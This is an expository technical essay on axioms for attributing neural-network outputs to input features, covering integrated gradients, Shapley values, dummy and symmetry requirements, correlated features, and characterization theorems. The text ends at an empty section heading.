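# Invariance and symmetry requirements as tests of explanations of neural networks

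## What it means for an explanation to track a model

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets using examples. The network turns an input (a photograph, a loan application, a sentence) into an output (a label, a probability, a next word). Because people don't choose the weights by hand, they can't simply look up why a given input led to a given output. Over the past decade, researchers have built dozens of methods that try to explain outputs after the fact, but these methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

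An invariance requirement specifies a change that should leave an explanation the same, such as replacing the network with another that computes exactly the same outputs. A symmetry requirement specifies things that an explanation should treat alike, such as two inputs that play the same role. Both are based on the idea that an explanation of a network's output should depend on the network, not on incidental details of the method that produced the explanation.

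### Scoring the features

We can write the network as a function $F$ that takes $n$ numbers, $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_n)$, called features, and returns a single number, such as its score for the label "dog". An attribution is a list of $n$ scores, one for each feature's contribution to the output.

A feature's contribution only makes sense relative to some alternative. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they consider what would have happened without it. Attribution methods therefore need a baseline $x'$, a reference input that represents the absence of the feature. For images, the baseline is often all black. Other common choices are the average input, a random training example or a blurred copy of the image.

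The simplest candidate for a score is the gradient, $\partial F/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the output changes with feature $i$. It misses a feature's contribution where the function has flattened out. Take a one-feature network whose output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the feature is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0.

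Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, repairs this by collecting gradients along the whole straight line from baseline to input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the flattening example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average gradient is one half and the distance is 2, so multiplying them gives the feature a score of 1, as it should.

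The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among players. Let $v(S)$ be the network's output when the features in the set $S$ have their actual values and all others sit at the baseline. Switch the features on one at a time in some order, note how much the output moves when feature $i$ comes on, and average over every possible order:

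$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(P_i^\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^\pi)\big]$$

Here $\pi$ runs over the $n!$ orders of the features, and $P_i^\pi$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in order $\pi$. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has too many orders to enumerate, so people sample them or use shortcuts. Integrated gradients needs between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations.

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value agree on a linear function. Let $F = 2x_1 + x_2$, with input $(3, 4)$ and baseline $(0, 0)$. The gradient is $(2, 1)$ everywhere, so integrated gradients gives $3 \times 2 = 6$ and $4 \times 1 = 4$. For the Shapley value, changing $x_1$ from 0 to 3 adds 6 whether it happens before or after changing $x_2$, and changing $x_2$ from 0 to 4 always adds 4. Both methods return $(6, 4)$, and the scores add up to 10, the full change in output.

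When features interact, the attribution can depend on the choice of baseline. Sarpong and Commey use $F = x_1x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$. From the baseline $(0, 0)$, integrated gradients splits the credit evenly, $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. From the baseline $(1, 0)$, it gives $(0, 1)$, because only the second feature changes between the baseline and the input. Both attributions are correct, but they explain the same prediction relative to different baselines.

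### Faithful and plausible

A list of scores can look sensible and still be wrong about the network. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues for separating plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's real grounds. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give that judge.

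Neither people's opinions of an explanation nor its usefulness to them can establish whether it tracks the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights told them nothing about how the model worked.

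A model's "reasoning process" is hard to measure, so more recent definitions replace it with something one can check. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call an attribution faithful, relative to a stated family of interventions and a tolerance $\xi$, if it meets two conditions. First, the change in output that the scores imply, $\hat\Delta$, must be close to the change observed on intervening, $\Delta$, with $|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \xi$. Second, the interventions must be of a kind that appeared in the model's training, since otherwise the observed change may only reflect how the model behaves on unfamiliar inputs.

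The small examples above show how much the stated family matters. For $2x_1 + x_2$, the scores $(6, 4)$ imply that resetting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 6, and it does. For $x_1x_2$ with the zero baseline, the scores $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ imply that resetting $x_1$ lowers the output by one half, but it actually lowers it by 1, to zero. Scores of $(1, 1)$ give the right drop for each single reset but imply a drop of 2 for resetting both, twice the actual drop. No pair of scores is right for all three interventions. An attribution can therefore be faithful about some changes and unfaithful about others, and no method that adds up scores can avoid this when the function is not additive.

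Practical measures of faithfulness can disagree about which explanation is better. Two of the best known evaluate a short list of features that an explanation presents as important. Sufficiency measures how much of the output remains when only those features are kept, and comprehensiveness measures how much is lost when they are deleted. Suppose a model outputs 0.5 if word A or word B is present, plus 0.3 if word C is present, and the input contains all three. Keeping only A preserves 0.5 of the output, while keeping only C preserves 0.3, so sufficiency favours the explanation "A". Deleting A doesn't change the output, because B is still there, while deleting C lowers it by 0.3, so comprehensiveness favours "C". In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that these two measures, and a third that compares predicted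 with observed changes, can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the others. They conclude that faithfulness is a shared but incompletely specified requirement, and that the intended use of the explanation has to supply the rest.

Here, faithfulness means how well an explanation predicts what happens to the model's output when someone changes the things the explanation names. This makes faithfulness a matter of degree, which is how Jacovi and Goldberg also urged treating it. The definition does not specify what kind of changes to make.

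### Inside the network

Scores for input features don't examine the inside of a network, but activation patching changes its activations, the values it computes on the way to its output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and stores its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum sentence while overwriting one chosen activation with the stored one, and measures how far the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this layer by layer shows where the model handles the landmark. It doesn't pick out the parts that deal with English grammar, since both prompts are in English. Copying an activation from a run that shows a behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the activation is enough to restore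 the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether the behaviour needs the activation, but this test misses parts that can each produce the behaviour alone, because breaking one at a time changes nothing. The results also hold only for the prompts used, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) adds that different metrics and different ways of corrupting the prompt can lead to different conclusions.

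A circuit is a subset of the network's components, with the connections between them, that carries out a given behaviour. The standard small example is a circuit that continues repeated sequences, so that after A B C A B the model predicts C. One component copies information about each letter to the position after it, so the position of C holds information about the B before it. At the second B, a later component finds the position that holds this information and raises the score of the letter there, C. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the usual standard for claiming that a set of components is a circuit. Removing the set should damage the behaviour, and the set on its own should reproduce it. Small circuits in real networks seldom meet both requirements. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation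 in the behaviour.

### Why anyone states requirements

An attribution can seldom be checked against a correct answer. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) separates what determines the label in the world from what the model uses. An explanation of the model has to match what the model uses, which is unknown. Researchers therefore turn to artificial cases. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) reports tests on pictures of simple shapes over busy backgrounds, where the correct attribution is assumed to be the shape. However, that assumption rests on inferring that the networks use the shape from their accuracy of about 99%. *XAI-Units* (2025) provides a firmer basis for comparison, using small models with known formulas from which the correct scores can be derived, although those scores are still relative to a baseline.

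Researchers can test explanations of an ordinary trained network only indirectly, and Sundararajan and colleagues found such tests unsatisfactory. One test scrambles the pixels with the highest scores and checks that the output falls. But the output might fall only because the scrambled picture is unlike anything the network has seen. Another test checks whether the high scores land inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. In their picture of a cabbage butterfly, some of the attribution falls on the leaf. That could be an error of the method, or the network could be using the leaf. With every empirical test they could think of, they could not tell whether a bad result came from the altered data, a flaw in the model or a flaw in the attribution method.

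So they turned to axioms, properties that any reasonable method should have on any network. According to Sarpong and Commey, the advantage is that a statement like "integrated gradients satisfies completeness" (its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline) is a theorem, true on every dataset. One can prove it without knowing what the network uses.

The 2017 argument is a little weaker now. If a model has seen inputs with missing pieces throughout its training, deleting a piece no longer produces an unfamiliar input, which rules out one of the three possible causes of a bad result. Madsen and colleagues trained their language model this way, but most networks have had no such training. Axioms also have drawbacks. Integrated gradients satisfies every axiom its inventors required on $x_1x_2$, but its scores still mispredict the effect of resetting a single feature.

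### What one varies

Every requirement in this family involves varying something and observing whether and how the explanation changes. Sorting the requirements by what varies separates several that are easy to confuse.

| What varies | Example | What the explanation should do |
|---|---|---|
| The features one compares | A feature that never affects the output; two features that could trade places | Give the idle feature zero; give the interchangeable ones equal scores |
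| The input | Adding a constant that the network cancels out; moving a picture sideways | Stay the same, or move along with the picture |
| The weights | Reordering the units inside a layer, which leaves the function as it was | Keep the input scores; let scores for internal units move with the units |
| The whole implementation | Two networks of different design with equal outputs on all inputs | Give identical input scores |

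Reordering units is also, strictly speaking, a change of implementation, but it has its own row because the architecture stays the same and one can specify in advance which weight changes leave the network's function unchanged. The requirement in the last row is reasonable for scores of input features but would be strange for a circuit, which is meant to describe how one particular network works.

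Barez and colleagues mention attribution methods that fail such tests by responding to input shifts that make no difference to the model. Such a failure is informative, but a pass is harder to interpret. A method that gives every feature of every network a score of zero assigns nothing to features the network doesn't use, treats interchangeable features equally and returns the same answer for any two equivalent networks. Only a requirement such as completeness rules it out. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) calls the general case trivial invariance, in which an explanation that is constant by construction passes every invariance test but is of almost no use.

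A passed test is even harder to interpret when the network was trained to pass it. Adding a term to the training objective that rewards explanations with the right invariances will probably produce them, but this can happen in more than one way. The network's behaviour may change so that it really does treat two features alike, and the scores reflect this. Or the scores may change while the behaviour stays the same. Jacovi and Goldberg cite work by Wiegreffe and Pinter, who deliberately trained models to copy another model's predictions while yielding different explanations, so training can change explanations without a matching change in behaviour. Meeting a requirement with no gain in faithfulness is cosmetic consistency. This leaves open whether passing a test shows that an explanation tracks the model, and whether the answer changes once someone has trained the model to pass.

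## Features that do nothing and features that are interchangeable

The simplest requirement concerns features that a network ignores. Feature $i$ is a dummy if changing it never changes the output, whatever values the other features have:

$$F(\ldots, x_i, \ldots) = F(\ldots, x_i^*, \ldots) \quad \text{for all } x_i,\ x_i^* \text{ and all values of the other features}$$

The dummy axiom requires a score of zero for every feature that has no effect on the model's output. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm*, call it null player, the term from game theory, and Sundararajan and colleagues call it sensitivity(b).

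Sensitivity(a) rules out the opposite mistake of giving no credit to a feature that matters. If the input and the baseline differ only in feature $i$ and produce different outputs, feature $i$ must get a non-zero score. This is only a partial converse of the dummy axiom. In the earlier example of $x_1x_2$ with the baseline $(1, 0)$, integrated gradients gave $x_1$ no credit, although the function depends on it. Sensitivity(a) allows this because $x_1$ has the same value in the input and the baseline.

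The plain gradient fails sensitivity(a) on the flattening network from the previous section, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is $z for positive $z$ and 0 otherwise. The output rises by 1 between the baseline 0 and the input 2, but the gradient at 2 is 0. Multiplying the gradient by the input, a common variant, also gives 0. Guided backpropagation, which sends the output score back through the layers by modified rules, has a similar problem because it passes nothing back through a ReLU unit that is off for the given input. Integrated gradients passes the test because it gives unchanged features a score of zero, so by completeness the one feature that changed gets the whole difference in output.

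The symmetry axiom concerns two features that can trade places:

$$F(\ldots, x_i, \ldots, x_j, \ldots) = F(\ldots, x_j, \ldots, x_i, \ldots) \quad \text{for all values of all features}$$

If two features are interchangeable and have equal values in the input ($x_i = x_j$) and in the baseline ($x'_i = x'_j$), they must get equal scores. The condition on values is needed because interchangeable features can contribute different amounts. For example, the features in $x_1 + x_2$ are interchangeable, but at the input $(1, 5)$ with a zero baseline, their scores should be 1 and 5.

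### A feature that copies another

These axioms are harder to apply when features are correlated. Suppose two columns of a table contain the same measurement, and a model outputs the first and ignores the second. Then $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, and $x_2 = x_1$ throughout the data. By the definition above, $x_2$ is a dummy. What attribution should $x_2$ receive when both columns contain the value $t$?

With Shapley values, the answer depends on how one fills in the missing features when computing $v(S)$. One can set them to a baseline, as before, here zero. Or one can fill them in from the data, averaging the output over the cases that match the known features, which gives what researchers call conditional Shapley values. If the measurement averages zero across the data, the two choices give:

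| Known features | $v$ with a zero baseline | $v$ filled in from the data |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0$ | $0$ |
| $x_1$ only | $t$ | $t$ |
| $x_2$ only | $0$ | $t$ |
| Both | $t$ | $t$ |

The choices differ only when $x_2$ alone is known. With the zero baseline, the model receives $(0, t)$ and returns 0. With the data, knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$, so the expected output is $t$. Averaging over the two feature orders gives attributions of $(t, 0)$ with the zero baseline. With the data, the first feature in each order gets $t$ and the other gets 0, so the average is $(t/2, t/2)$.

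An inexact copy also gets a nonzero score. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses a version in which each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and $x_2$ matches $x_1$ with probability $p$. When both are 1, the conditional score of $x_2$ is $(p - \tfrac12)/2$, so a perfect copy gets 0.25 and a copy that is right 90% of the time gets 0.2.

This is compatible with the theorem that the Shapley value satisfies the dummy axiom, which people often use to justify the Shapley value. As Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) explain in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Shapley's axioms are about $v$, and the $v$ in the right-hand column changes when $x_2$ becomes known. The theorem therefore holds for $v$, while the dummy axiom fails for $F$, the function that people want to explain.

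### Which answer is right

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, regard $(t/2, t/2)$ as a mistake. They trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients, with ten features each, using lasso regression, which drops unneeded features. The model kept three: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. The other seven were dummies, but conditional Shapley values gave them non-zero scores. They point out that such scores could lead an auditor to conclude that a model uses a feature forbidden by a fairness rule when it does not.

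They also found a more basic problem with estimating these values directly from a table. If every number in a patient's record is unique in the data, knowing any one number identifies that patient. The first feature in each order therefore gets all the credit, and all ten get equal scores, whatever the model does. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data is enough to cause this. Averaging over similar patients helps, but the scores then depend on how similar the patients have to be.

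Janzing and colleagues defend $(t, 0)$ with a causal argument. They distinguish the features of a person or object in the world from the numbers the program receives as inputs. These inputs cause the program's output, however the features are related in the world. To find the effect of one input, one should therefore set it without changing the others to match. In practice, this means drawing the missing features from the data without regard to the known ones, which gives "interventional" or "marginal" Shapley values. For the copied feature, these are again $(t, 0)$.

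The main objection is that this feeds the model inputs that can't occur. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives an example from census data, in which a person whose marital status is "never married" can be assigned the relationship "husband". Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland object on similar grounds in risk management, where such inputs can give highly correlated features implausibly large scores.

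Whether $x_2$ is a dummy depends on the model's output on inputs like $(0, t)$, which never occur.

The models $F = x_1$ and $G = x_2$ give the same output on every real record, but the dummy feature is $x_2$ in $F$ and $x_1$ in $G$. We can see this from the formulas, but for a trained network, which feature is the dummy depends on how the network behaves when $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ, and the training data contains no such cases.

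Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. For a loan applicant who wants to know what to change, they favour interventional scores. They trained a model to predict defaults on a peer-to-peer lending site, then reset each applicant's features to their averages, starting with the highest-scoring features. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional scores. This result was close to guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional score is exactly how much the prediction changes when that feature is reset to its average. Janzing and colleagues' test on linear models has the same weakness, since they measured errors against this quantity.

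Chen and colleagues prefer conditional values when the aim is to learn about the world. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. A lasso model tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, including some that matter. Conditional values gave credit to the dropped genes too, and identified more of the 40. The researchers conclude that the dummy axiom isn't useful in general. But they could also get interventional values to spread credit across correlated genes by training an elastic net instead, which keeps more of those genes, so the credit reflects what the model uses.

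Under the definition of faithfulness used here, $(t, 0)$ is the better explanation of the model. Resetting $x_2$ alone doesn't change the output, which matches a score of 0. A score of $t/2$ would wrongly imply a drop. Conditional scores can still be useful for finding proxies. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives the example of redlining, where a lender's model might avoid using race but rely on a proxy for it. A non-zero score for race could then be a helpful warning, but the score alone doesn't distinguish a model that uses race from one that uses something correlated with it.

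Part of the disagreement comes from the word "irrelevant". Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, separate several meanings. Applied to the copied feature, with the model's output as the thing to predict, they give different verdicts:

| A feature is irrelevant if... | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| the function doesn't depend on it | Relevant | Irrelevant |
| on its own, it carries no information about the output | Relevant | Relevant |
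| it adds no information to the other features | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| the best possible predictor does as well without it | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |

In the last two rows, even $x_1$, the only feature the model uses, is irrelevant because $x_2$ can replace it. The conditional score of $t/2$ is a compromise between the second and third rows, averaging the $t$ that a feature contributes on its own and the 0 that it adds once the other is known. Raskutti and colleagues prove that the first and third meanings coincide if the features fully determine the output, no feature is redundant given the rest, and some technical conditions hold. A copied feature violates the redundancy condition.

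Another response is to change the axiom. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) states a version that guarantees a zero score only if neither the model nor the probability of the data depends on the feature. This version does not guarantee a zero for the copy, $x_2$, because changing $x_2$ alone turns a possible record into an impossible one and so changes the probability of the data.

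Researchers still disagree about which version to use. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard and sets the marginal one aside. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) warns that credit for irrelevant features undermines the use of Shapley values in scientific discovery. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated a third version clearest. That version draws every missing feature independently of all the others, which produces even more impossible inputs. The ratings are evidence of plausibility but don't show which version is most faithful.

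### Equal credit and causal order

The symmetry axiom also has disputed cases. Sundararajan and Najmi consider $F = x_1 + x_2$, where each feature is independently 1 or 2. The first is 2 with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$. At the input $(2, 2)$, the Shapley values are $1 - p$ and $1 - q$. If $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.1$, the features get 0.1 and 0.9, even though they are interchangeable and have equal values. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues reply that a value further from its average contributes more to an unusual output. Their reply fits the axiom as stated above, because the averages serve as the baseline here and are unequal (1.9 and 1.1).

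Frye and colleagues object that equal credit can be wrong when one feature causes another. If $x_1$ fully determines $x_2$, they argue, one might want to give all the credit to $x_1$. Their asymmetric Shapley values do this by averaging only over orders that put causes before their effects, and by filling in missing features from the data. For $F = x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ causes $x_2$ to be a copy of it, the only allowed order gives all the credit to $x_1$, although the model uses both features in the same way.

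Frye and colleagues tested asymmetric Shapley values on a neural network that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, accounting for about 3 percentage points of the model's 85% accuracy. They explain that sex predicts many of the later features, including marital status, occupation and working hours. The asymmetric value helps show how income relates to sex in the data, but it doesn't show how much the network's output would change if only the entry for sex changed.

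In the copied-feature example, if $x_2$ causes $x_1$ and the model reads only $x_1$, the asymmetric scores are $(0, t)$, so all the credit goes to the feature the model ignores. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers what it describes as a more direct and robust way to use causal knowledge. Its method keeps all the orders, but computes $v$ from what would happen if someone set the known features in the world and let the effects follow. Here it gives $(t/2, t/2)$. It also separates direct from indirect effects, showing that $x_2$ affects the output only through $x_1$. This separation answers the objection better than unequal credit alone, because a reader can see which part of the score comes from the model and which from the world.

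### Atoms with identical scores

Equal scores can also reveal a fault in a network. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to networks that predict whether a molecule will act on a given target, such as a protein. These networks receive the type of each atom and, for each pair of atoms, the type of bond or the distance between them. In one network design, several atoms in the same molecule got identical scores although they were bonded to different atoms, a difference that a chemist would expect to matter.

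The researchers found that the architecture didn't fully combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs. As a result, all atoms of the same type with the same number of bonds of each type contributed identically to the output. The scores looked wrong because the network was missing chemistry it should have used, but they accurately reflected how the network worked.

The symmetry axiom alone couldn't have established this. It guarantees that interchangeable features get equal scores, but other features can get equal scores too, by coincidence or because the method is crude. The identical scores gave the researchers a reason to inspect the architecture, where they confirmed the fault. The case also shows a risk in training a network to equalise credit between features, because equal scores would then be weaker evidence that the network treats the features alike.

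### Planting a feature that does nothing

A proof that a method satisfies the dummy axiom may not carry over to the approximations that people run. *Do Explanations Explain?* (Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues, 2022) tested this by planting irrelevant features in images. The researchers made 1,000 images, each by starting from random noise and optimising two patches against a trained image classifier whose weights were kept fixed. One patch raised the score of a chosen class, A. The other raised the score of a different class, B, while changing the score of A as little as possible, whether or not the first patch was present. An explanation of the score for A should therefore give the second patch no credit.

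In another experiment, the researchers designed two patches, either of which could produce the full score for A by itself. Removing one made almost no difference while the other remained. A method should credit both in this case, and they measured how closely the credit for one tracked the credit for the other.

| Method | Credit for the idle patch (lower is better) | Correlation between credit for the two sufficient patches (higher is better) |
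|---|---|---|
| Extremal perturbations | 0.047 | −0.680 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.135 | 0.243 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.534 | 0.212 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.704 | 0.703 |
| Plain gradient | 0.835 | 0.310 |
| DeepSHAP | 1.03 | 0.221 |

Extremal perturbations searches for the smallest region that preserves the output, so it leaves out an idle patch. But when either of two patches would preserve the output, it tends to include only one. Guided backpropagation does best in the right-hand column, but Khakzar and colleagues caution that it also credits the idle patch, so it may be highlighting everything. Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from activations late in the network, does reasonably well on both tests. DeepSHAP, a fast layer-by-layer approximation of Shapley values, gives the idle patch more credit than any other method in the table.

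The result for integrated gradients doesn't contradict the proof that the method gives dummies a score of zero, because the planted patch isn't a dummy in the axiom's sense. The optimiser made the patch harmless when fully present or fully absent, but integrated gradients also uses the faded images in between, where the patch may affect the score for A. Even removing patches completely still changed the output by about 7% on average. The experiment does show a limitation of integrated gradients, which is that it can credit a patch whose removal hardly matters.

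In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) set a network's weights by hand so that they would know what it uses. They argue that designing the data isn't enough, because a network can learn something other than what was intended. One network they trained reached 100% accuracy using only the objects near the edge of the picture, although those in the centre were equally informative. Their hand-built network has 17 layers and about 675,000 weights. It counts the pixels of certain colours and outputs which colour is most common. Every pixel in the coloured patches matters equally, and the plain background doesn't matter.

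Each method's score measured how much of its credit fell on the relevant pixels and how many of those pixels it covered, with a pass mark of 0.5 out of 1. Integrated gradients failed with the usual black baseline and passed when the baseline was the actual background colour, a very dark grey. The pass is weaker evidence for the method than it seems, because background pixels then match the baseline and integrated gradients gives them zero credit whatever the network does with them. DeepSHAP found the relevant pixels but was often wrong about whether they raised or lowered the network's score.

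Zhang and colleagues also used their network to check a common test of faithfulness, which adds pixels back to an image in order of their scores and records how the output changes. The test's ranking of attribution methods had a correlation of 0.42 with the ranking based on the known relevant pixels. When they made the network respond erratically to unfamiliar colours, as trained networks can, the correlation fell to 0.02. This supports the worry from 2017 that a change in output may reflect only the strangeness of the altered image.

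A hand-built network can show that a method fails, but a method that passes may still fail on a trained network. Zhang and colleagues also covered only an older kind of image network, not transformers, the design behind today's language models. In their 2025 survey, *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Deng, Pei and colleagues concluded that no way of evaluating attributions was widely accepted as objective, and that different evaluations often favoured different methods.

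## What the axioms determine together

Most features of a real network are neither idle nor interchangeable, so the dummy and symmetry axioms leave their scores open. Attribution theory adds two axioms that apply to every feature. Write $A_i(F)$ for the score of feature $i$ in the function $F$, with the input $x$ and the baseline $x'$ held fixed. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the change in output between baseline and input:

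$$\sum_i A_i(F) = F(x) - F(x')$$

Linearity requires the scores of a weighted sum of functions to be the same weighted sum of their scores:

$$A_i(aF + bG) = a\,A_i(F) + b\,A_i(G)$$

If someone averages the outputs of two networks, for example, the attribution of the average must be the average of the two attributions.

Completeness puts the scores in the same units as the output, so a score of 0.2 accounts for 0.2 units of the change in output. It restricts little by itself, because a method that always gives the whole change to the first feature satisfies it. Together with the dummy axiom, it determines the scores for any function that depends on a single feature. The other features are dummies and get zero, so that feature must get the whole change. Linearity extends this to any sum of one-feature functions, $f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$, where each feature gets the change in its own term.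 Methods that satisfy all three axioms can therefore differ only in how they score interactions, which are terms such as $x_1x_2$ that are not sums of one-feature functions.

### Which axioms single out which method

The Shapley value is the only attribution of a payoff function $v$ that satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and symmetry. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) proves this using unanimity games, in which $v$ is 1 if every member of some set $T$ is present and 0 otherwise. Features outside $T$ are dummies and get 0. Members of $T$ are interchangeable, so they get equal scores, and by completeness each gets $1/|T|$. Every possible $v$ is a weighted sum of unanimity games, so linearity determines the scores for every $v$.

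*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) reaches the same result by replacing linearity with a form of consistency: if switching on a feature adds at least as much to one model's output as to another's, whichever other features are on, then the feature's score must be at least as high for the first model.

Either way, the theorem takes $v$ as given, and the previous section showed that one network yields several possible choices of $v$. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that this makes the uniqueness result meaningless for explaining models. That is a little harsh, since the theorem determines the attribution once someone has chosen $v$, but it doesn't help them choose.

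Integrated gradients belong to a family called path methods. A path method moves from the baseline to the input along some path $\gamma$ and credits each feature with the change in output that its own movement causes:

$$A_i^\gamma(F) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(t))}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i(t)}{dt}\,dt$$

Integrated gradients uses the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value with a fixed baseline averages over $n!$ paths, each of which moves one feature at a time. For smooth functions, every path method satisfies completeness, because the changes along the path add up to the total change. It also satisfies linearity, because derivatives and integrals are linear, and it gives dummy features zero attribution, because the derivative with respect to them is zero.

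In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance (equal attributions for networks that compute the same function). They also claimed that integrated gradients is the only path method that satisfies symmetry, but both claims had gaps.

The claim about path methods relied on a theorem from economics about cost sharing. In that setting, extra demand never lowers the total cost and nobody pays a negative share. A network's output can fall when a feature rises, so its attributions must be allowed to go negative. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that this difference allows paths that double back. One example is $F = x_1x_2$, with baseline $(0, 0)$, input $(1, 1)$, and a path that raises $x_1$ to 2, raises $x_2$ to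 1, and then lowers $x_1$ back to 1. The output rises by 2 while $x_2$ moves and falls by 1 while $x_1$ returns, so the scores are $(-1, 2)$. This method satisfies all four axioms, but it gives $x_1$ a negative score even though raising $x_1$ never lowers the output anywhere on the path. The economic theorem covers only averages of monotone paths, on which no feature turns back.

Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no score be negative if the output never falls as features move from baseline to input. The methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages of monotone path methods. The proof adds to the network a linear function steep enough that the sum never decreases. The economic theorem then applies to the sum, and linearity lets one subtract the added function's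 scores. Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether the original four axioms allow anything other than averages of path methods, monotone or not.

The claim about symmetry fails for a simpler reason. The symmetry axiom constrains a path only when two features have equal values in both the input and the baseline. As Lerma and Lucas (2021) point out in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, a method can take the straight line in those cases and a curve in all others. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give a compact example for features between 0 and 1:

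$$\gamma_i(t) = x'_i + (x_i - x'_i)\,t^{(x_i - x'_i)^2}$$

For $x_1x_2$ at the input $(1, \tfrac12)$ with a zero baseline, this path gives scores of $(0.4, 0.1)$ and integrated gradients give $(0.25, 0.25)$, and symmetry allows both.

The other axiom needed is affine scale invariance, which requires that converting a feature from Fahrenheit to Celsius not change its score. Suppose two features both go from 0 to 1, and one is ahead of the other for part of the path. Then there is a symmetric function that changes only on that part of the path, and the two features get unequal scores. Symmetry therefore requires the two features to stay equal along the whole path. Affine scale invariance extends this result to other endpoints, because rescaling the features turns the diagonal of a unit cube into the straight line between any baseline and input.

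Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove several such characterizations. In the table, proportionality means that if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, scores are proportional to the features' values. Symmetric monotonicity means that if the output always responds at least as strongly to one feature as to another, the first feature's score per unit of change must be at least as large as the second's, even when the two features belong to different functions.

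| Axioms | What satisfies them |
|---|---|
| Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetry, all applied to $v$ | The Shapley value of $v$ |
| Completeness, linearity, dummy, non-decreasing positivity | Averages of monotone path methods |
| Symmetry and affine scale invariance, among methods with a single monotone path | Integrated gradients |
| Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | Integrated gradients |
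| Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity (smooth functions) | Integrated gradients |

Integrated gradients can be undefined for networks with sharp corners. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the straight line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ runs along the crease, where neither partial derivative exists. Lerma and Lucas showed that the 2017 proof of completeness overlooked such cases. Their own proof requires that the function be differentiable at almost every point of the path and that its output never change faster than some fixed rate.

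### Same axioms, different scores

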